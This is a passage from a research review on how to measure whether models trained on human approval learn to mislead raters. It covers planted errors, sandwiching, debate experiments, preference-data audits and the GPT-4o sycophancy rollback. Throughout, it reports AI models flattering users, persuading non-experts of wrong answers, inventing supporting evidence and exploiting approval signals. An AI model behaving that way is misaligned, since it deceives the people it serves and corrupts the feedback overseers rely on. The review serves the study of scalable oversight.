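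Planted errors can also yield an estimate of how many natural errors escape notice. Biologists estimate the fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing what share of a later catch carries marks. The formula is

natural errors = natural errors caught / share of planted errors caught

Suppose raters catch 60 of 100 planted errors and 30 natural errors in the same outputs. If they catch natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, the outputs contain 30 / 0.6 = 50 natural errors, and the raters missed 20. If they catch natural errors at only half that rate, 30%, the outputs contain 30 / 0.3 = 100, and the raters missed 70.

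| Natural errors caught, compared with planted | Catch rate | Natural errors in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| Three-quarters as often | 45% | 67 | 37 |
| Half as often | 30% | 100 | 70 |
| A quarter as often | 15% | 200 | 170 |

Chance matters much less than this assumption. With 100 planted errors, a measured rate of 60% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 50% to 70%, which would put the total between 43 and 60. Planting a thousand errors would narrow that range but would not show whether natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

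*To Err Is Human* (2025) provides real figures for this calculation. An AI checker caught 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI papers. In a separate set of 60 published papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, of which people confirmed 263. Dividing 263 by the 60% catch rate gives about 438 mistakes in total, so the checker would have missed about 175. The paper claims only that the checker's count may be conservative. That caution is reasonable, because at half the catch rate the total would be 877.

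Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, suggests estimating the number of errors separately for each type. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, each natural error of that type they find counts as ten. He points out that this fails for any type that no reviewer catches, because the formula divides by zero and an unknown number of errors drops out of the estimate.

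The assumption is especially doubtful for a model trained on human approval, because training may remove mostly the errors that raters notice, while errors planted by hand aren't selected this way. In the general run by Wen and colleagues, the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, so a catch rate measured on the starting model's errors would have been almost twice the true rate for the trained model.

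In a study at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues reported that labellers found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% for the worst. Better summaries explain some of that, but the larger models' answers were harder to critique even when the study counted only answers with a flaw that labellers had found. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, sampled ChatGPT many times on hard competition problems and assembled pairs of passing and failing programs that contractors struggled to tell apart in 20 minutes without running the code. AI critiques did not significantly help the contractors.

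### Do planted errors look like real ones?

Much of the recent work on planting errors tests AI systems that review scientific papers. Their catch rates do not carry over to people, but anyone planting errors for human raters faces the same difficulties in making them fair.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 conference papers, one per copy. They graded each contradiction by how many steps of argument separated it from one of the paper's main claims. The reviewing systems caught fewer contradictions as the number of steps grew. Human raters read 50 of the altered passages and judged that 34% did not flow coherently from sentence to sentence and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

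A rater might reject an altered summary because the edit reads awkwardly, without understanding the error, which would inflate the catch rate. Experimenters can check for this by asking people to guess which passages were edited without seeing the source. They can also make harmless edits to correct outputs, so that awkward wording doesn't reveal which outputs contain errors.

Teo and colleagues argue that unnatural wording should make planted errors easier to find, and all the systems they tested did worse on real mistakes in withdrawn papers than on planted ones. Their own system caught over 70% of the planted contradictions in main claims, but raised a concern similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in only 26% of the withdrawn papers. But the papers came from different fields, and the reasons for withdrawal were sometimes vague.

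This appears to contradict McAleese and colleagues, who found natural bugs easier to catch than planted ones. The results probably differ because the natural errors were collected differently. A rater had already caught each of the natural bugs in ordinary work, while the mistakes in withdrawn papers had got past their authors before the papers appeared. Neither set is a random sample of natural errors, so neither gives the true ratio between the catch rates for natural and planted errors. Careful experts would have to search a random sample of outputs exhaustively to measure that ratio, which is the work that planting was meant to avoid.

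An error can also be planted in a way that makes it impossible to find. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, made sure that the evidence against each of 145 planted errors remained in the edited paper. For example, if an edit changed a speed-up in the introduction from 2.25 to 2.5 times, the results still gave 2.25. Without that check, a low catch rate might reflect errors that no reviewer could have found.

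Alharbi also found that a short instruction to cross-check claims raised the AI reviewers' detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. People might respond in the same way. Raters who know that a study contains planted errors, or who are asked to list every flaw, will probably search harder than raters who only judge whether an answer is good. To measure what training could exploit, experimenters should therefore give raters the instructions they get in ordinary work and reveal the planted errors afterwards.

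The number of errors per output also matters. A reader who has found three serious mistakes in a paper may stop looking, which could partly explain the poor results of the *BMJ* reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) spread twelve errors over three copies of each paper, at three levels of severity from subtle to blatant, and kept a fourth copy without planted errors to measure false alarms. A study with human raters could use the same design, as long as no rater saw two copies of the same output.

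### Errors of omission

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. His first attempt was too easy for the AI reviewers, so he made the errors subtler, in part by deleting text. The best single system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, he removed the statements about pre-registration and about having reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that they were missing.

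Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught the most errors also tended to make the most comments. One caught 66 errors with 704 comments, or about 70 per paper. It may have caught some of those errors simply by making so many comments.

Human reviewers have trouble with omissions too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. No experimenter had planted these deficiencies, so the low detection rate was not a result of how errors were planted.

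Readers can check a false statement on the page, but they will notice an omission only if they know what should be there. A checklist can supply that knowledge. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, novices with a checklist tool and an online training module correctly judged the reporting of 6.39 out of nine items per paper on average, compared with 5.03 for the usual peer-review process.

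A model can mislead raters without stating anything false, for example by leaving out a side effect or a cheaper option. A study that plants only false statements would therefore overestimate how well its raters catch misleading answers. When the omitted fact is in a source text, as with some of the misleading summaries by Saunders and colleagues, raters can find it by reading that text. Advice usually has no source text, so the experimenter needs to list what a good answer must include before deleting anything.

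### Weakness without exploitation

Planting errors shows which ones raters miss, but not whether training leads a model to make them, because the experimenter chose the errors.

Suppose raters catch 90% of arithmetic slips and 20% of omissions. An experimenter plants 50 of each, and the raters catch 55 of the 100. The model's own wrong answers consist of 80 slips and 20 omissions before training, and 20 slips and 80 omissions after it.

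| | Slips | Omissions | Caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the experimenter | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Model's errors before training | 80 | 20 | 76 |
| Model's errors after training | 20 | 80 | 34 |

Raters catch 55% of the planted errors whenever the experimenter runs the test, because it uses neither version of the model. Meanwhile, they catch three-quarters of the first version's errors but only a third of the second's. Only comparing the two versions reveals this drop, and the experimenter still needs a control model to establish its cause.

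Planting can help with that comparison if researchers insert the same errors into outputs from both versions and have blinded raters look for them. Only the text around the errors differs, so if raters catch 60% of them in the starting model's text and 45% in the trained model's, training has made a given error harder to spot.

However, this design would probably miss much of the effect that Wen and colleagues reported, because an inserted error has no invented quotations or statistics supporting it. The inserted sentence might also stand out more in polished prose, which would raise the catch rate for the trained model and hide some of the exploitation the study is meant to measure.

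## Non-expert raters set between a model and experts

Planting errors works when the experimenter knows what is wrong with an output. Raters often face a harder situation, in which the model knows more about the subject than they do. Researchers study this situation with sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise the model and experts check the result.

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, which had been trained on a great deal of text about illness but tended to answer like a random internet user. She asked how people who knew less than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had. She suggested picking a task on which the model falls between two groups of people, then helping the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. For example,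 people who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as expert engineers could. In the comments, she agreed with a reader that the experts, and any data from them, must stay out of the training entirely.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental protocol. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but does not use it reliably. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts review its behaviour only after that, and compare the model with one trained under their own supervision.

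### What the two gaps measure

The gap between non-expert and expert judgments can be used to measure exploitation. If experts mark 100 of the model's answers as wrong and non-experts approve 50 of them, the false positive rate is 50%. But on questions with two options, raters who guess at random would also approve about 50. The gap therefore reflects both the model's persuasiveness and the raters' ignorance. To separate the two, researchers need to know how often similar people choose the wrong option without seeing the model's output, and how often they approve wrong answers from the same model before training.

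Sandwiching experiments can also compare non-experts who have the model's help with the model alone. If the model is right 75% of the time and non-experts accept all its answers, they will also be right 75% of the time. A lower score means that their checking made them less accurate, while a higher one means that they caught some of the model's errors or already knew some of the answers.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

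Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY questions with five minutes per story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

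| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed more than half of the gap between participants and experts on both tasks. These figures exclude one participant per task who scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%) and so did not qualify as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, but real supervisors would not.

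Participants' average confidence rose with the model's help, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The increase roughly matched the gain in accuracy, but Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

The MMLU result may not reflect any skill at supervising the model. If participants knew a share k of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, their unaided score implies that k is about 43%. Suppose they then kept the answers they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else:

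43% + 57% × 57.2% ≈ 76%

That is almost exactly what they scored with the model. The calculation assumes that people recognise which answers they know, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the ones they do. For QuALITY the same rule predicts 72%. Participants scored about five points higher, perhaps because they could search the story for the model's quotations.

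Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected the same strategy of deferring when in doubt and reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one, and a second dataset showed the same pattern. QuALITY showed no such relationship. Longer conversations on MMLU may reflect harder questions, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that cross-examining the model produced the gain. Deferring when in doubt will add less as models come to know everything their users know.

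### One adviser or two opposed ones

A reader of Cotra's post had suggested that researchers could turn capable people into non-experts by withholding time or facts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the facts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Advisers who had the story argued for one of two options, using their own words and short quotations that the interface marked as genuine. In some sessions, a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen option, which was wrong half the time. In others, two advisers argued for opposite options. The judge could question the advisers and decided when to stop.

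Nineteen people at New York University, mostly undergraduates on the debating team, acted as both advisers and judges. GPT-4 also acted as an adviser.

| Advisers | Sessions | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, opposed | 154 | 84% |
| One person | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 on both sides | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 alone | 76 | 80% |

Judges did better with two opposed human advisers than with one (p = 0.04), though the researchers added the single-adviser sessions months after the study began, and the participants had changed in the meantime. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, the adviser was hiding the decisive evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. An opposing adviser has a reason to quote that evidence.

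*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) also withheld QuALITY stories from judges, and used language models of different strengths as advisers. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers, and their accuracy fell. When the adviser is wrong half the time, agreement can rise while accuracy falls only if judges accept more wrong answers, so the stronger advisers must have persuaded them of more errors. In both studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser.

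The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues began with no opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19 and judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views. Across 448 sessions of each kind, judges again reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with a single adviser. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, a single adviser increased confidence about twice as much as a debate did (20.0% against 9.9%).

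### An adviser assigned to the wrong answer

Experimenters can directly measure persuasion towards error by telling an adviser to argue for a wrong answer. The correct answer is known in advance, so every acceptance is a false positive. Unlike a planted error, the wrong answer comes with the best argument the adviser can make for it.

Judges accepted the wrong answer from dishonest human advisers 40% of the time. This is less than the 50% expected from guessing, though Michael and colleagues describe it as successful deception. Judges evidently learned something even from advisers who were trying to mislead them, since the quotations were real and the judges could ask questions. They did much better with honest human advisers, accepting the right answer about 88% of the time if the sessions were evenly split between honest and dishonest advisers. To measure persuasion towards error, researchers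 should subtract the rate at which similar judges choose the wrong option without an adviser.

The judges' stated probabilities tell a worse story than their accuracy. Their score for each session was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the session. Unlike the payments in the programming task of Wen and colleagues, this rule rewards honest probabilities. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges with a single human adviser averaged −1.24 despite being right 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for length, but sessions averaged four rounds, so the penalty explains at most 0.2 of the shortfall of 0.24. The rest implies that some judges were highly confident in wrong answers.

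GPT-4 was much less successful at misleading people. Judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong option (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies revealed which side the adviser was on, whereas an honest adviser left judges in some doubt. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models mislead when instructed to.

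Non-experts may have little natural defence against a model that is better at misleading them. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, when people had little confidence in their own answers, language models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Sandwiching excludes most such people by design, because it recruits raters who do not know the answer.

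### Advisers who are usually right

Judges have no reason to defer to an adviser who is wrong half the time, but a real assistant is usually right, and users know it. In two studies, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on 75% of the questions in both studies, so participants who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

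In the first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each option, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked (the paper names GPT-4 in places), and then gave their probabilities again. They could not consult outside sources, and spent a median of seven minutes per question. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. Half knew they could earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 became substantially more accurate when it imitated their way of questioning it. The bonus had no detectable effect.

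| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the chat | 55% |
| After the chat, no opposing arguments | 69% |
| After the chat, with opposing arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Participants as a whole reached 71% accuracy, significantly below the model alone (p = 0.007). Reading the opposing arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis it did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

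The questions the model got wrong matter most for rater exploitation. Each of the 192 participants had one, and 72 (38%) answered it correctly. Before the chat, participants had answered 55% of all questions correctly, which suggests that the model drew people towards its errors. The comparison is imperfect because the questions the model got wrong may also have been harder for people. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the chat.

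Participants resisted the model's errors somewhat. On average, a person who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer would have moved to about 82% when it was right and about 69% when it was wrong.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, and each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Participants gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. They could not use other AI systems. A random half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Everyone earned $17.50 per question. The last 39 participants also earned $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly.

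The list did not help. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who did not (p = 0.19), and their final probabilities for the right answer were no better. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), but the difference disappeared among the last 39. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would have led a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have worked.

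The researchers also recruited ten people to answer the questions using only web search. They also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that searching alone is as good as searching after reading the model's answer, but the results don't suggest that the answer improved accuracy for people who had 20 minutes and a search engine.

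Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching the question, even when the answer was wrong and even when they would be paid for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who finds that one claim in an answer is true may take it as support for the conclusion. The search results may also have made the wrong option look better, even to people who hadn't seen GPT-4's answer. Comparing these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

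Neither study found an overall advantage for the simple aids it tested. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any supervision method helped human judges do better than just hearing from a leading model that chooses which side to argue. Their own studies don't settle whether more elaborate methods could.

### Non-experts who specify a website

The experiments above all use multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to a task without an answer key. A non-expert asks an AI system for a website but can describe it only in general terms. Their system breaks the request into a tree of small decisions and, for each one, asks the user to choose or rank a few options. The user can also answer that they don't know or don't care. The system then writes a requirements document, and an evaluator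 in the expert role calculates the share of the intended requirements that the document satisfies.

With GPT-5 as the model, the documents satisfied 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% with no conversation. The paper's headline gain of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55%, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. But Gemini scored higher (46%) with no conversation than after an ordinary one, and its gain over no conversation is only about 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain over no conversation is about 4%.

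Language models played most of the human roles. DeepSeek-R1 simulated the users in the 37 test cases, and another model scored the documents. But the researchers also ran a test with human users and had people score some of the finished websites. The results are therefore better evidence about the method of asking questions than about what non-experts can achieve under expert review.

The score also measures only how well the document matches the user's intention, not whether the user believes that it does, so it does not show whether anyone was fooled. Zhou and colleagues went on to train the system with reinforcement learning on user feedback alone, and such a system could learn to ask questions that make users feel understood without improving the document. Researchers could detect this by asking users to approve or reject each document, before and after the training, and comparing their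 verdicts with the experts' scores.

### Advisers told to persuade and advisers trained on approval

Michael and colleagues call their single adviser a "worst-case variant" of RLHF because a non-expert has to judge claims from a source that may be misleading them. The researchers instructed the adviser to mislead, so this is a case of induced sophistry. The experiment shows how readily non-experts accept errors from such an adviser, but it doesn't test whether ordinary training would produce one.

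A model told to mislead raters may not mislead them as much as a model trained on their verdicts could. GPT-4 lied unconvincingly when told to argue for a wrong answer, whereas training on raters' verdicts would reward whichever arguments convinced them. In the studies by Bowman and by Recchia, nobody told the model to mislead. But neither study compared the model with an earlier version that had not been trained on human approval, so the errors that participants accepted cannot be attributed to that training.

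A proposal that Recchia and colleagues credit to Roger (2024) comes closer. A model picks one side of a question and argues for it, a rater states how likely that side is to be right, and this probability becomes the model's reward. Sandwiching would then require non-experts to supply the ratings and experts to supply gold labels only at the end. To measure exploitation, researchers would take questions on which the model argues for the wrong option both before and after training, and put them to three separate groups of non-experts. The results might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

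| What the non-experts hear | Share who choose the wrong option |
|---|---|
| No adviser | 45% |
| Starting model | 55% |
| Model trained on non-experts' ratings | 70% |

The 45% reflects the difficulty of the questions and the raters' lack of expertise. The starting model's arguments add 10 points, and training adds another 15. A control model trained on expert labels would show how much of those 15 points comes from optimizing for non-experts' approval.

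## Auditing feedback collected from real use

Most of the studies described so far put recruited people into situations designed by researchers. Participants judged answers about stories they could not read, or shopped for televisions in a hypothetical purchase. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes choose the question, know why they are asking it and are affected by the result. An audit examines records of this use, such as preference datasets, votes on public websites, thumbs-up clicks and conversation logs, to see what people reward.

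These records are also much larger than any laboratory study. Wen and colleagues had raters judge 250 questions for each comparison, while one of the audits below covers more than a million votes. Some of the records are used as training data, so auditing them examines the actual training signal instead of a laboratory imitation. For example, Wen and colleagues' general reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

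### Annotators and users

Paid annotators follow instructions, rate whatever they receive and usually have no personal interest in the questions, whereas users judge answers to their own questions without instructions and often give no rating. An annotator may accept a fluent answer on an unfamiliar subject, but a user may accept an answer because it confirms the user's own beliefs, which an annotator has no particular reason to favor. Evidence that annotators accept a kind of error therefore doesn't establish that users would, or the reverse.

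User feedback is distorted because many users don't give any, a problem that doesn't arise with annotators. For illustration, suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied with their answers, 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs up, and 5% of the others click thumbs down. The developer receives 14 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down, an approval rate of 48%, although 70% of users were satisfied. If a friendlier tone doubles the share of satisfied users who click, approval rises to 65% with no change in satisfaction.

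Voters on Chatbot Arena fall somewhere between the two groups. They write their own prompts, but they visit the site to compare models. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) points out that such sites make people evaluators, often adversarial ones, which leads to very different conversations from ordinary use. Voters can also be hasty. *RSI Arena* (2026), a similar site that ran for four days during a conference, counted a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers. Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 passed the checks. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, so passing such a check is weak evidence that people read two plausible answers carefully.

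### Which features predict a preference

To find out what wins a preference, researchers often fit a formula much like the reward model's, with measurable features added:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)))

Here β_A and β_B are the general strengths of the two language models that wrote the answers. Δ_f is the difference between the answers in some feature f, such as length, formatting, confident wording or agreement with the user. γ_f is the weight of that feature. A positive weight means that raters tend to choose the answer with more of the feature when the other terms in the formula are held constant.

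*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of this approach. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The study used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' preferences published by Anthropic. It described each pair of responses by 23 features and used a logistic regression to predict which response the crowdworker chose. The regression was right 71.3% of the time on held-out data, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model (roughly 72%). Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. The result became a standard explanation for sycophancy because it showed that the human data contained the incentive.

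Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous models. In an analysis of bold text alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they added four other kinds of formatting, and to 11% when they also added length and language. An 11% increase in odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Variety of vocabulary was a stronger predictor (17%), and its estimate changed little across versions of the analysis.

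Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. Its advantage in odds was 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they voted after several. People who read more may rely less on appearance, but users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have already differed from those who stopped.

The shrinking estimates show how hard it is to attribute a preference to one feature, since long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. More seriously, better models may also format their answers better. If formatting were only a distraction, removing its influence should bring the ranking of models closer to their results on tests with correct answers. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with seven such tests, and the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven, although no difference was statistically clear. They conclude that separating bias from quality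 requires changing the presentation in an experiment while keeping the content fixed, as Cai and colleagues did with AI judges.

### Agreement with users who are right or wrong

Matching a user's beliefs is a fault only when the beliefs are mistaken. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore graded the user's claim as well as the response. An AI grader placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a test, it matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 items.

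They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared four responses at a time. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
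|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. Their interpretation fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was strongest on invalid moral claims, which are the claims where agreement does the most harm.

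The table is also the best available evidence that findings about one kind of rater may not hold for another. When more was at stake for the user, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena voters and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among HH-RLHF crowdworkers. The raters may or may not explain this difference, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and models. Arena voters usually compared two different models, so the more agreeable response may sometimes have come from the better model.

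### Rechecking the answers people preferred

Users can prefer a feature of an answer without being fooled by it. To test whether they were fooled, researchers can have experts check a sample of the preferred answers. *Search Arena* (2025), a dataset of over 12,000 votes on models that search the web, includes a small check of this kind. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. The check tested whether users voted at random, and found that they did not. The other 32% could include cases where users fell for a convincing error, but also cases where the experts did not know what the user needed.

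Medical answers allow a stricter check because experts can state in advance what a safe answer must contain. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred answers tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria, for both short and long case descriptions, and were systematically longer. These results come closer to showing that people reward the wrong qualities, but they don't show that any model learned to exploit those preferences.

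Checking only the preferred answers also measures the share of them that are wrong, not the false positive rate. In the illustrative tables at the start of this report, a rater approved 55 answers, of which 20 (36%) were wrong. Training that made more answers right cut this share to 20% (12 of 61), although the false positive rate stayed at 40%. To calculate the false positive rate, auditors also need to check a sample of the answers that people rejected.

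### What users did afterwards

Another way to test a favourable rating is to compare it with the user's later behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. AI classifiers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or dictating a message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

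The classifiers also looked for signs of resulting harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted on the AI's guidance in ways that did not reflect their own values. Many had sent a message the AI drafted and regretted it at once. In 0.048%, users had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, and most still expressed the belief and not regret. Later behaviour therefore reveals a misleading answer only if the user finds out and says so in the same conversation, and the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound. A developer could match ratings with events outside the conversation, such as whether a programmer later reversed a change the model had suggested.

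Potts and Sudhof looked for failures that users never mentioned. They used WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access in return for the release of their anonymised conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled 10,000 of the transcripts, each marking whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted to the failure.

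The annotators agreed on 86% of cases when they read the transcripts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement). Potts and Sudhof then had the two models and a third one tag each transcript for 63 signals, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. The annotators made their decisions from a short report of the tags, without seeing the conversation. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.84.

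The second pair of figures overstates the labels' reliability, because both annotators read the same summary and any mistake in it misled them equally. On the underlying signals, kappa was only 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence, the signals that matter most for rater exploitation. Nobody compared the final labels with human gold labels.

Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled 100,000 transcripts with the same procedure. It classed 63% of them as failures, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no sign of a problem. Much of this silence occurred because the user wrote only one message in 63% of the conversations and so had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible in this sense. In the most common type, the conversation ended without solving the user's problem, and a user who gave up may have seen that the answer was bad. The type closest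 to rater exploitation is what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, in which the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

The researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the remaining failures could hardly have been visible, since no user ever saw the new answers.

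### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback going wrong in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

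The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy and several were more concerned about its tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

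Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models early. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

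The case shows that approval from real users can rise, or at least look good, while experienced testers detect a decline. It is weaker evidence about what caused the decline, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, published no figures, and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward. The A/B test compared versions of the model, which most audits don't do, but it measured only whether users liked the model, not whether its answers were right.

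### When the raters change

In audits that span months, the people judging may also change while the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed, and voters did not know which models they were judging.

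The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models, from a base averaging 17.1%. It also rose among returning voters, so a change in who visited the site cannot fully explain the trend. The log does not contain the prompts, but the trend remained after controlling for their language, difficulty and content. The ranking was much steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

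At that rate, a developer who collected ratings of a starting model in January and a trained model in July would find about ten points more outright rejection even if the two models were identical. This drift could hide a real gain in persuasiveness. Rating both versions in the same weeks avoids the problem. Where that is impossible, auditors can estimate the drift from other unchanged models and adjust for it, which in this study reduced the average monthly trend from 1.40 points to 0.19. Chen and colleagues also cite two audits of Arena's rankings. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that the rankings are sensitive to which models the site samples and how, and Huang and colleagues (2026) found that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first.

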